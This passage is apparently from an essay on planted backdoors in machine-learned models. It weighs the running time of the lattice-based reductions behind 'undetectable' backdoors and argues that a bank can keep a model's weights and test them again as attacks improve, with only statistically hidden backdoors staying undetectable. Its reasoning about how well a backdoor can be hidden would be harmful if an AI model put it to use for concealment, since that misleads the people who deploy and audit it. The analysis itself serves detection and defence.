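The reduction also adds running time. If it had to run a detector n¹⁰ times to solve a lattice problem in n = 400 dimensions, that would be about 2⁸⁶ runs. A detector that needed only 2⁴⁰ steps, which take minutes on an ordinary computer, would then give a lattice algorithm with 2¹²⁶ steps. By standard estimates, existing methods need about 2¹¹⁷. The detector could therefore expose the backdoor within minutes without contradicting anything known about lattices. This overhead doesn't affect the asymptotic theorem because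 n¹⁰ is a polynomial.

Designers of encryption standards choose parameter sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need and adding a margin, and they revise the sizes when attacks improve. Someone planting a backdoor would have to make the same estimate and also guess how attacks will improve, because a delivered model cannot be updated in secret. A bank can keep the model's weights and test them again whenever someone publishes a better lattice algorithm, just as intelligence agencies can record encrypted messages today in the hope of decrypting them later. Only the statistically hidden backdoor would be no easier to detect with better algorithms.
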